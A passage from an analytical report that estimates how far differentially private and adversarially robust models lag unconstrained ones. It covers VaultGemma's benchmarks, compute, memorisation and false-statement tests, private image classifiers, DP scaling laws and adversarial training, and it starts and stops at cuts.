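| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 62 | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia with no options given | 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma is far behind Gemma 3 1B on every benchmark except SocialIQA, where the gap is three points. Compared with GPT-2, it leads on TriviaQA, is level on ARC-Easy and trails by nearly nine points on HellaSwag. It also trails GPT-2 by 2.5 points on PIQA, but each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so that gap is not much larger than chance would produce.

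The tie on BoolQ is no evidence of either model's ability, because the answer to about 62 percent of the questions is yes, and a model that always answered yes would score as well as both. VaultGemma's ARC-Challenge score is not much more informative, since it is within the margin of error of guessing.

GPT-2's score on ARC-Challenge is probably an error, though it still appears in the second version of Google's technical report. It would put GPT-2 ahead of Gemma 3 1B, which beats it by 7 to 34 points on every other test they share. Other models from the years after GPT-2 also scored lower:

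- In *Pythia* (2023), which describes a family of open models for research, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 26.0 and the 12-billion one 31.8, both without worked examples in the prompt.
- In *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J scored 36.0 with five worked examples. It took the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX to reach 41.0.
- A fine-tuned version of GPT-2 1.5B scored 31.14 with 25 worked examples, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*, a record on the main site for sharing open models. The next size down, GPT-2 Large, scored 25.77 in Hugging Face's records.

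Different scoring rules could explain a few points of the difference but are unlikely to explain all of it. If GPT-2's true score is around 31, its lead over VaultGemma on this test is about 5 points instead of 13.

Google's technical report lists VaultGemma's HellaSwag score of 39.09 as measured without worked examples, while its model card lists the same score as measured with ten, so one label must be wrong. The error probably matters little, since the fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 51.28 with ten examples, and an independent test of the original on Hugging Face gave 50.89 with scoring adjusted for answer length.

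Google probably made that adjustment to VaultGemma's score, because an unadjusted 61.04 for Gemma 3 1B would be well above the 53.8 that the much larger GPT-NeoX scored without it. If Google had not, VaultGemma would be level with the original GPT-2, which scores only 40.04 unadjusted. Since it probably did, VaultGemma's deficit on HellaSwag is real, and may be nearer twelve points than nine. Even GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, scored 45.62.

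VaultGemma averages 46.4, GPT-2 47.5 and Gemma 3 1B 63.7, excluding ARC-Challenge and also SocialIQA, for which GPT-2 has no score. Google's description of VaultGemma and GPT-2 as similar is fair, though much of the similarity comes from VaultGemma's lead in trivia offsetting its deficit on HellaSwag.

### Five years or six

OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published results in February 2019 but withheld the largest version over fears of misuse. It released the full weights in November 2019. VaultGemma came six years and seven months after the announcement and five years and ten months after the full release, so Google's estimate of "roughly five years" is low by either measure.

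A slightly later model would justify the shorter figure only if it too was no better than VaultGemma. But *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper from May 2020, reports a 1.3-billion-parameter model that was clearly better on three benchmarks. Without worked examples, it scored 75.1 on PIQA, 54.7 on HellaSwag and 19.7 on TriviaQA. A non-private model of similar size had therefore overtaken VaultGemma at least five years and three months before VaultGemma's release.

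The lag also differs between abilities. On HellaSwag it is more than six years, because GPT-2 Large came out in August 2019 and already scored higher than VaultGemma. On TriviaQA it is shorter than the comparison with GPT-2 suggests, because GPT-2 never reached VaultGemma's score. A little under six years is a reasonable summary, but the comparison includes only one older model, so the figure could easily be off by several months.

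Google compared models of similar size, but the capability lag defined earlier is measured against the best unconstrained model of any size. The two methods give about the same lag here because GPT-2 was among the largest and best language models of early 2019. They could differ by years for a private model that matched a small model from 2023.

### The computation behind the lag

Comparing models of equal size leaves out what it cost to train them. VaultGemma's total can be worked out from its configuration. Each step used about 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 530 million tokens, so 100,000 steps used 53 trillion. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives

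6 × 10^9 × 5.3 × 10^13 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 operations

The training set has 13 trillion tokens, so the model saw each sequence about four times on average. The calculation is an underestimate because it leaves out the extra work of clipping each example's gradient separately.

Google trained Gemma 3 1B on 2 trillion tokens, according to its Gemma 3 technical report, which works out at 1.2 × 10^22 operations. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much computation GPT-2 took, but the hardware used to train it sets an upper limit. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, according to a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026). At a top speed of about 1.2 × 10^14 operations a second each, those chips could have performed at most 2.4 × 10^21 operations, and in practice chips run well below top speed.

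| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | unknown | at most 2.4 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Gemma 3 1B | March 2025 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| VaultGemma | September 2025 | 1 billion | 53 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 |

VaultGemma took at least 130 times as much computation to train as GPT-2 and performed about as well, and it took about 27 times as much as Gemma 3 1B but performed far worse. The second ratio leaves out the computation used to train the larger model that the Gemma 3 models were trained to imitate. Even so, describing VaultGemma only as five years behind omits that it also took many times more computation than the current model it trails.

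Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, which is the same size as VaultGemma, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, using 1.8 × 10^21 operations. It scored 70.7 on PIQA and 56.9 on ARC-Easy. VaultGemma scored slightly lower on both, with about 175 times the computation.

Today's methods would need far less computation than Pythia's. The post that Willison quotes also reports that Karpathy's open-source project nanochat can now beat GPT-2's average over 22 tests after 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. At their normal top speed, the eight chips could perform about 9 × 10^19 operations in that time, so VaultGemma used more than 3,500 times as many. This only roughly estimates the *compute multiplier* for private training, because nanochat's training data was chosen partly to do well on such tests and nobody has run VaultGemma on the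 same 22.

With k = 3,500 and effective compute growing sixfold a year, the earlier formula gives a lag of about four and a half years. This is close to Google's figure, but partly by luck. The number of operations needed to train a model of GPT-2's ability fell only about 27-fold in seven years, or 1.6-fold a year. Cheaper computation accounts for the rest of the roughly 590-fold drop in price. At 1.6-fold a year, the same multiplier would give a lag of more than 17 years, which reaches back to long before anyone had trained a model like GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic gains are smaller in small training runs, so a growth rate estimated at the frontier does not apply to a model as small as VaultGemma. The multiplier is therefore a better measure of VaultGemma's compute penalty than any number of years calculated from it.

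### A fair comparison at equal compute

The full GPT-3 is the closest match to an unconstrained model with VaultGemma's computing budget, as its training took almost exactly the same number of operations. Without worked examples, it scored 81.0 on PIQA, 68.8 on ARC-Easy and 51.4 on ARC-Challenge, against VaultGemma's 68.0, 51.8 and 26.5. A developer with that budget could therefore have trained a far better model in May 2020. The same budget would have produced only VaultGemma's level of ability at some date before GPT-2, when nobody was training language models on anything like that scale.

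GPT-3 is also 175 times larger than VaultGemma and much more expensive to run. A company that wants a small model for phones may care more about running costs than the one-off cost of training, which would make Google's comparison at equal size more useful to it. A laboratory deciding whether to train its largest model privately is limited mainly by its training budget, so the comparison with GPT-3 fits its situation better.

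A proper test would need two further models, neither of which Google has reported. The first would be a non-private version of VaultGemma with the same design, data and 53 trillion training tokens, so that privacy was the only difference. Gemma 3 1B is a poor substitute because its data and training recipe are different. The second would be trained without privacy using the same 3.2 × 10^23 operations, at whatever size worked best. By a common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, that would be some 50 billion parameters. Both models would need the same tests, number of worked examples and scoring as VaultGemma. Converting the gaps into years would then require older models whose computation is known.

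### Does VaultGemma memorise its training data?

To test whether the privacy guarantee worked in practice, Google took about a million samples of training text and gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each. Google counted a sample as memorised if the model continued with the exact next 50 tokens, and as approximately memorised if up to 10 percent of the continuation differed. VaultGemma produced no matches of either kind, while every non-private Gemma model in the comparison produced some.

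The size of this improvement depends on the comparison model. Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's data and older training recipe, reproduced about 400 texts per million. But the newer Gemma 3 1B, which has no privacy guarantee, reproduced only about five per million. Finding none in a million is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three per million, so VaultGemma is hard to tell apart from Gemma 3 1B on this test. VaultGemma also has a proof that covers every sequence in the training data, including those Google didn't sample, and extends to attacks nobody has tried yet.

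A random sample consists mostly of text that appears only once, which language models rarely memorise anyway. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) tested repeated text instead. It started with 15,000 passages from a benchmark built on the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Each passage appears there at least five times, and its first 50 tokens always have the same continuation. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages were usable. The table gives the percentage that each model continued correctly for 50 tokens on one attempt.

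| Model | Exact | Up to 10 percent different |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6 | 21.2 |

VaultGemma reproduced about 30 percent fewer passages than the non-private models nearest to it. With five attempts per passage, its rate of exact reproduction rose to 9.8 percent, compared with 13.6 percent for Gemma 2 2B. When Diwan and colleagues asked for 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma's rate fell to 4.3 percent.

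None of this breaks the privacy guarantee, which weakens each time a text is repeated in the training data. Much of the repeated text is also not private. In one of the study's examples, VaultGemma correctly completed a long code for checking a file from its first half, and text of this kind is copied across the web. The 30 percent reduction is hard to attribute to privacy alone, because Gemma 2 2B is twice as large as VaultGemma and larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is similar in size to VaultGemma but had different training data. The study also doesn't include a non-private model as weak as VaultGemma, such as GPT-2, which would show whether weaker models reproduce less text even without privacy training.

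Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of the answers contained a real person's details, which they could confirm online. They note that this doesn't prove memorisation, since they have no access to the training data.

### Privacy and false statements

Preventing a model from learning rare facts would be less of a problem if the model then answered "I don't know". Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested whether private models generate more false statements instead. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, split the text into single claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that the real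 article supported.

| Topics | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (124 articles) | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science (231 articles) | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles (250) | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma was less accurate than every non-private Gemma model on all three sets. Its large lead over GPT-2 on AI topics was expected, because most of the products in those articles did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-2. The science articles date from after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 could not have, yet VaultGemma was only as accurate as GPT-2 on them.

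Equating VaultGemma with a 2019 model is therefore misleading in both directions. VaultGemma can write about events after 2019, which no 2019 model can do. But where both models have some knowledge, six more years of text gave VaultGemma no measurable advantage in accuracy.

The same study also compares models that differ mainly in privacy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with and without DP-SGD. On AI topics, 37.7 percent of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 percent with ε = 16 and 31.6 percent with ε = 8. GPT-J scored 32.9 percent without any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at the stricter setting, ε = 8, added no measurable knowledge. The losses were smaller on science topics, where accuracy fell from 56.1 percent to about 53.5 percent at both privacy levels. Human annotators who checked 30 of the articles on AI topics also found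 more unsupported claims from the private models, although they often disagreed with the automatic checker about individual claims.

Ramesh and colleagues think the noise itself is part of the cause. On the new articles, their private models spread probability over more possible next words than the ordinary ones did, which makes a wrong name or date more likely. On articles that GPT-J had trained on before fine-tuning, the order of the most likely words stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed.

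They also tested how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it. They invented facts about fictional places, such as the capital of a made-up country, and trained a small GPT-2 on them for 15 passes, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total.

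VaultGemma answers 11 percent of TriviaQA questions, more than GPT-2 does, although these thresholds, taken literally, would mean that a model with its ε of 2 could learn no facts. The thresholds don't carry over because ε alone does not determine how much noise reaches the model. VaultGemma's batches of half a million sequences dilute the noise far more than a small experiment can, and a common fact may occur in many thousands of its training sequences.

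## Whether the privacy lag shrinks with scale

VaultGemma gives the privacy lag for one model at one date. Image classification has a longer record, because researchers have trained private classifiers on CIFAR-10 for about a decade and on ImageNet since 2022. Comparing their results with the earlier table of record accuracies shows how the lag has changed. For language models, Google has published scaling laws that predict how the results of private training change with more computation, more data and a looser privacy guarantee.

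### Private learning without an AlexNet moment

Before 2012, most image classifiers relied on handcrafted features, such as edge detectors. AlexNet, a deep network that learned its own features, beat them by a wide margin on ImageNet. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, showed that private learning had not yet had its "AlexNet moment", because handcrafted features still outperformed learned ones. They passed CIFAR-10 images through a ScatterNet, a set of fixed filters not learned from data, and used DP-SGD only to train a classifier on the output. A linear classifier reached 67.0 percent accuracy at ε = 3, and a small neural network on the same features reached 69.3 percent. The best private network trained directly on the pixels had reached only 66.2 percent, with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 7.53.

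Handcrafted features help because private training allows only a limited number of noisy steps, and good features let the classifier learn more from each one. They also cap accuracy at a low level. Even when trained without privacy, the linear ScatterNet classifier reached only 71.1 percent.

To find out how much data a deep network would need to win, Tramèr and Boneh added 500,000 labelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They concluded that private training from pixels needs about ten times as much data to beat the handcrafted features. Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, offer a theoretical reason. In their analysis, a private network learns the useful pattern in its images only if the product

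n · ε · SNR

is large enough, where n is the number of training images and SNR is the strength of the pattern relative to irrelevant detail. When this condition is the binding one, halving ε means doubling either the data or the strength of the pattern. The analysis covers a two-layer network and leaves out clipping, so it can't predict how much data a real classifier needs.

### Deep networks overtake handcrafted features

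In April 2022 De, Berrada and colleagues, in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), raised the CIFAR-10 record without outside data to 81.4 percent at ε = 8. They started from a standard deep network that scored 50.8 percent on held-out images and changed its training one step at a time:

- Ordinary networks rescale their internal signals using the whole batch, which mixes information between images and breaks the privacy calculation. Rescaling each image separately gave 66.3 percent.
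- Increasing the batch from 256 to 4,096 images gave 70.0 percent.
- Standardising the network's weights gave 71.2 percent.
- Averaging the gradients of 16 cropped or flipped copies of each image before clipping gave 78.4 percent. This uses up no extra privacy budget, because the copies together still make one clipped contribution.
- Averaging the network's parameters over the course of training gave 79.7 percent.

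Even larger batches and more copies per image helped produce the final score on the official test. But much of the advance over 2020 depended on the looser guarantee. At ε = 3 the new method scored 70.7 percent, barely above ScatterNet's 69.3, and at ε = 1 it scored 56.8 percent, below ScatterNet's 60.3. Neither team counted the privacy loss from trying out many settings on the same data, so the true guarantees are somewhat weaker than the stated ones.

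ImageNet was much harder. De and colleagues reached 32.4 percent accuracy at ε = 8, up from 6.9 percent in earlier work, and *TAN Without a Burn* (Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles, 2023) raised this to 39.2 percent. Both scores are well below the 52.9 percent that unconstrained systems had reached in 2010.

In the newest CIFAR-10 result, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) add randomness to the network's predicted probabilities during training instead of to its gradients. They reach 83.0 percent accuracy at ε = 1 and 88.2 percent at ε = 4, but their privacy guarantee is weaker than the others because it covers only the images and treats the labels as public. That may suit a hospital whose diagnoses are already in a public registry.

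### More images, private or public

One way around the shortage of data is to train privately on a far larger collection. In *ViP*, Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) trained a vision model at ε = 8 on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. They then fitted a linear classifier to its features using ImageNet, without privacy, and got 55.7 percent accuracy, about the same as AlexNet. In *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to caption 233 million web images, also at ε = 8, and reached 65.8 percent in the same kind of test.

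The other way is to pretrain on public images without privacy and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning on the sensitive ones. Tramèr and Boneh had already reached 92.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way at ε = 2. De and colleagues reached 96.7 percent on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on ImageNet, and 86.7 percent on ImageNet after pretraining on JFT-4B, Google's internal collection of four billion labelled images. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) used a larger network in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* and reached 88.5 percent on ImageNet at ε = 8 and 86.8 percent at ε = 1.

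The table dates each result by the first year in which the unconstrained record was at least as high.

| Source | Year | Public pretraining | Test | ε | Accuracy | Frontier year | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | 2020 | None | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 69.3 | 2010 or earlier | At least 10 |
| De and colleagues | 2022 | None | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 81.4 | 2011 | 11 |
| Rao and colleagues, public labels | 2026 | None | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 88.2 | 2012 | 14 |
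| De and colleagues | 2022 | None | ImageNet | 8 | 32.4 | 2010 or earlier | At least 12 |
| Yu and colleagues | 2023 | None | ImageNet | 8 | 55.7 | 2012 | 11 |
| Sander and colleagues | 2024 | None | ImageNet | 8 | 65.8 | 2014 | 10 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 2020 | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 92.7 | 2014 | 6 |
| De and colleagues | 2022 | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 96.7 | 2017 | 5 |
| De and colleagues | 2022 | JFT-4B | ImageNet | 8 | 86.7 | 2019 | 3 |
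| Berrada and colleagues | 2023 | JFT | ImageNet | 8 | 88.5 | 2020 | 3 |

Without outside data, the lag on CIFAR-10 has grown. Private accuracy rose by 19 points between 2020 and 2026, a gain that unconstrained classifiers had made in about two years. Unconstrained classifiers went from 82.0 to 90.5 percent between 2011 and 2012, while private ones have been in that range for more than four years. The lag is much shorter with public pretraining. The two models trained privately on web images are about a decade behind, the later one slightly less.

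Each lag could be off by about a year because the records are yearly, and the plateau in CIFAR-10 records after 2014 distorts the lags further. For example, the pretrained model of De and colleagues scored 96.1 percent at ε = 4, which matches the 2014 record and gives a lag of eight years. At ε = 8 it scored only 0.6 points more, but the lag drops to five years.

Part of each lag is also unrelated to privacy. The network behind the 81.4 percent result scores a little over 95 percent with ordinary training, which puts it eight years behind the 2022 frontier. Privacy accounts for the other three years. On ImageNet, De and colleagues' pretrained network scored 88.5 percent when they fine-tuned it without privacy, two years behind the frontier, so privacy added one year. Berrada and colleagues' result splits the same way, since their network scored 1.4 points higher without privacy.

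### The noise-batch ratio

All the CIFAR-10 results without public pretraining use the same 50,000 training images, so they can't show what happens when private data grows along with computation. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, studied that question for text. Their central quantity is the *noise-batch ratio*, the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient, measured in units of the clipping limit:

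noise-batch ratio = σ / B

VaultGemma's ratio of noise level σ to batch size B was about 1.2 × 10^−6. The privacy guarantee depends on σ, B and other settings, but how well the model learns depends mostly on this ratio.

McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in hidden words in a passage. The versions ranged from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They trained each size with 18 noise-batch ratios from 2^−6 down to 2^−23, and also with no noise, for up to 128,000 steps. Every run used batches of 1,024 sequences, and they imitated much larger batches by adding less noise.

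This gave them a grid of losses for different model sizes, numbers of steps and noise levels. After smoothing the grid, they extended the training curves beyond 128,000 steps by fitting

loss = E + A / T^α

where T is the number of steps and E, A and α are constants fitted separately for each model size and noise level. To predict the best private model for a given budget, they proceed as follows:

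1. Fix the computation, the privacy budget ε and the number of people N whose text is in the training data.
2. List the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that use exactly that much computation.
3. For each combination, calculate the smallest noise-batch ratio that satisfies the guarantee.
4. Read the expected loss off the grid, interpolating between measured points, and choose the combination with the lowest loss.

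At 10^22 operations, the best private model has about 10^8 parameters, compared with about 10^10 for ordinary training. Much of the difference comes from the noise. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger receives noise ten times as long, while the clipping limit stays the same. The smaller model also leaves more computation for bigger batches and more steps. It trains on roughly 170,000 tokens per parameter, versus about 20 under the usual rule for ordinary training.

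Choosing the configuration this way let McKenna and colleagues reach the same loss with between a fifth and a hundredth of the computation that less suitable configurations used. A developer who trains a private model with settings meant for ordinary models will therefore measure a much longer lag than privacy requires.

### Where extra computation stops helping

Bigger batches dilute the noise only up to a point. Berrada and colleagues give a rough formula for the privacy budget, ε ≈ B√T / (σN), which rearranges to

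σ / B ≈ √T / (εN)

The right-hand side does not depend on batch size. Once batches are large enough for the formula to hold, enlarging them further requires proportionally more noise, because each person's text is used in more of the steps. Only more people, a larger ε or fewer training steps will then reduce the ratio.

McKenna and colleagues estimate the amount of computation beyond which loss (lower is better) barely improves. The table gives some of their estimates, with the best model size for each.

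| People | ε | Useful computation, in operations | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 2.8 × 10^17 | 4.6 million | 5.89 |
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10^19 | 17 million | 3.73 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 130 million | 2.26 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 330 million | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 16 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 330 million | 1.32 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 8.5 × 10^22 | 330 million | 1.36 |

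A loss of 2.26 means the model gives the hidden word a geometric average probability of about 10 percent, and a loss of 1.36 means about 26 percent. With 100 million people, raising ε from 1 to 16 helps about as much as having ten times as many people. But it makes the privacy guarantee far weaker, since the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to nearly nine million.

The ceiling's exact position is uncertain. For 100 million people at ε = 1, it is about 10^20 operations in the paper's main text and some fifty times higher in the appendix, which is the source of the figures above. The curve may begin to flatten at the lower number and be nearly flat by the higher one.

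### What the ceiling does to the lag

Suppose a developer has text from 100 million people, keeps ε at 1 and has 10^20 operations to spend. If its computing budget grows fourfold a year, about as fast as the largest training runs, it reaches even the higher ceiling in less than three years. Until then its private models keep improving, though by less and less. After that they stall while unconstrained models keep improving, so the lag grows by a year every year. The compute multiplier then stops being useful, because no amount of computation will bring the private model's loss much below 2.26.

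A better training method could still lower the loss. De and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 29 points with the same images and the same ε, so a limit calculated for one private training method does not necessarily apply to others.

The alternative is to add people. Between one million and 100 million people at ε = 1, each tenfold increase in their number raises the ceiling nearly 140-fold. To keep the ceiling ahead of a computing budget that grows fourfold a year, the developer would need about 1.9 times as many people each year. Starting from 100 million, it would need everyone alive within about seven years. Raising ε as well would slow the growth in the number of people needed, but it would weaken the privacy guarantee every year.

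Increasing the computation, privacy and data budgets together avoids the stall. McKenna and colleagues found that repeatedly doubling either computation or the privacy budget alone reduces noise by less each time, while raising both together keeps reducing it at a steady rate. The same is true of computation and data. The lag then need not grow, but it stays constant only if private models improve as fast as frontier models, and McKenna and colleagues did not measure whether they do.

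To train a model with a billion parameters in the best way, McKenna and colleagues suggest collecting data from a billion people, roughly one in eight of the world's population, with ε at about 10 and about 10^23 operations. That much computation pays for

10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

or about 33 sequences of 512 tokens per person. Without privacy, they note, a similar budget could train a model with about 20 billion parameters on two billion examples.

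The data requirement depends heavily on what a developer promises to protect. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee protects sequences of text, and its training data contained nearly 13 billion of them, so Google didn't need data from a billion people. If the guarantee protected everything a person has written, the same data would contain far fewer records.

All of this is an extrapolation for current systems. The largest run in the grid used about 3 × 10^20 operations, so the predictions for 10^22 and above depend on assuming that less noise has the same effect as a larger batch. McKenna and colleagues tested this assumption on their smallest model and found it only partly true. At medium and high noise, smaller real batches gave a lower loss, which they could not fully explain. The results also come from BERT, which fills in hidden words, while current language models write text one token at a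 time. Nobody has converted these losses into scores on the benchmarks used to date the frontier. The ceiling is better supported because it follows largely from the privacy calculation, which is the same for any model.

### Fine-tuning a public model

Pretraining on public data avoids the ceiling, because the base model can use as much computation as its developer can afford. A better base model can also improve the private models built on it. At ε = 8 on ImageNet, Berrada and colleagues got 87 percent accuracy from a pretrained network with 255 million parameters and 88.5 percent from one with 947 million. If this continues, private fine-tuned models will improve along with frontier models, and their lag will stay roughly constant.

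Language models fine-tuned privately still perform worse than those fine-tuned in the ordinary way. *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap substantial and cites earlier losses of several points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The paper's method updates only some of a model's layers, which it chooses by training temporarily on synthetic examples under the worst disturbance that noise of the expected size could cause. At ε = 5, this raised the average score of OPT-350M, a small open-weight model, from 64.99 to 67.34 percent on four of the GLUE tests.

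Ngong, Near and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Model Initialization and Self-Distillation*, improve the starting point instead. They train the model on filtered synthetic text, fine-tune it privately, then train it further on its own refined outputs. An automatic judge rated the results above those of plain DP-SGD in 78 percent of cases. Both studies measure gains over other private methods, so neither gives a lag in years.

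Organisations with sensitive data face a second lag. Sha and colleagues point out that many of them can't send their data to an outside company, so they have to fine-tune a model they can run themselves. That is usually an open-weight model, which is about three to ten months behind the closed frontier even before they add noise.

### Whether public data is really public

In a 2022 position paper, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini argued, among other criticisms, that the usual tests make this approach look better than it is. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both consist of everyday photographs, so pretraining on one prepares a model very well for the other. Sensitive data such as medical scans may not resemble anything in a public dataset.

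Tramèr and Kamath later helped to test this in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026). A large model pretrained on web images classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly with no further training, but its AUC was only 59 percent on chest X-rays and 51 percent on eye scans. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 50 percent is guessing. The CIFAR-10 result amounts to ε = 0, since the model used no private data. A short lag on CIFAR-10 after public pretraining may therefore reflect what the model learned from public images and reveal little about private learning.

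Private fine-tuning helped on the eye scans. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached an AUC of 80.8 percent at ε = 8, compared with 83.6 percent without privacy, but fell to 69.3 percent at ε = 1. The best published result without privacy was 95.1 percent, so privacy accounted for only 2.8 points of the 14.3-point shortfall at ε = 8. Berrada and colleagues had better results on chest X-rays, with 89.2 percent at ε = 8, compared with 90.0 percent for the same model without privacy and 93.0 percent for the best published system. Pretraining on everyday photographs can therefore carry over to medical images, but how well varies with the task and the privacy guarantee.

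The more basic objection is that data on the public web may itself be sensitive. People post things for one audience that they would not want a model to repeat to another, and they appear in text and photographs that others upload without asking them. Private fine-tuning does not protect this material in the base model. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), a talk on fine-tuning Google's Gemma models, the company's engineers say they aim to protect only the fine-tuning data.

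Given this objection, the relevant lag depends on whose data needs protection. For a hospital that wants to protect only its own patients' scans, the short lags from public pretraining apply, provided the pretraining suits its images. If the people in the web data deserve the same protection, the base model needs private training too, and the lag is about ten years for image models and almost six for VaultGemma.

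## Image classifiers trained to resist attack

An *adversarial example* is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers have trained classifiers to resist such attacks for about as long as they have trained private ones, and on the same benchmarks, so the earlier table of record accuracies can also be used to convert the accuracy lost to this constraint into years of progress. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, gives two main scores for each classifier. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test images it classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly after a standard attack has altered them.

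An ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scores 94.78 percent on clean images and zero under attack. The most robust network scores 93.68 percent on clean images and 73.71 percent under attack. By this comparison, robustness lowers clean accuracy by about one point. Compared with the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5 percent, the loss is nearly six points.

### How adversarial training works

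Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average error on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average error after each image has undergone the most damaging small change. In symbols, it solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f_θ the network with weights θ, L the error and δ the change to the image. The term ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, and ε is the limit on it. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, so each value can move by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, ε is usually 4/255.

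Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it:

1. Start from a small random change to the image.
2. Calculate whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the error.
3. Move every value a small fixed distance in the harmful direction.
4. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually ten times, then update the weights using the altered image.

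Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that adversarial training with ten attack steps takes nine times as much compute as ordinary training. A rough count gives about the same ratio. If a forward pass through the network takes one unit of compute, a backward pass takes about two, one for the weights and one for carrying the error back towards the image. An ordinary training step therefore takes three units. An attack step skips the part for the weights and takes two, so ten attack steps take 20. Their training loss then needs a full step on both the original and the altered image, which adds six. The total is 26 units, compared with three for an ordinary training step.

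Robust networks need more compute per training step, and they also need to be larger and to train on far more images. With effective compute growing sixfold a year, needing nine times the compute per step would alone mean a lag of about fifteen months. The current leading robust network trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic, and used over 10^21 operations, compared with at most 2.4 × 10^21 for OpenAI's GPT-2.

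A WideResNet-28-10, a common network for CIFAR-10, takes about 10^10 operations to classify one image, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). Training it on the 50,000 training images 200 times, a typical schedule, therefore takes about 3 × 10^17 operations. It reaches 96.0 percent clean accuracy, which is higher than that of the leading robust network, even though the robust network used over 3,000 times as much computation. Most of that extra computation went into robustness, so 3,000 is not the multiplier for clean accuracy alone.

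### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that accuracy and robustness to attack can conflict in principle. In their example, a classifier can use one feature that matches the correct label, say, 95 percent of the time, and many weak features that are each barely better than chance but together predict the label almost perfectly. An attacker can't change the first feature but can shift each weak one slightly, which is enough to make them predict the wrong label. Ignoring the weak features makes a classifier robust to this attack but limits its accuracy to 95 percent.

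They proved that if the reliable feature is right with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − d has a robust accuracy of at most

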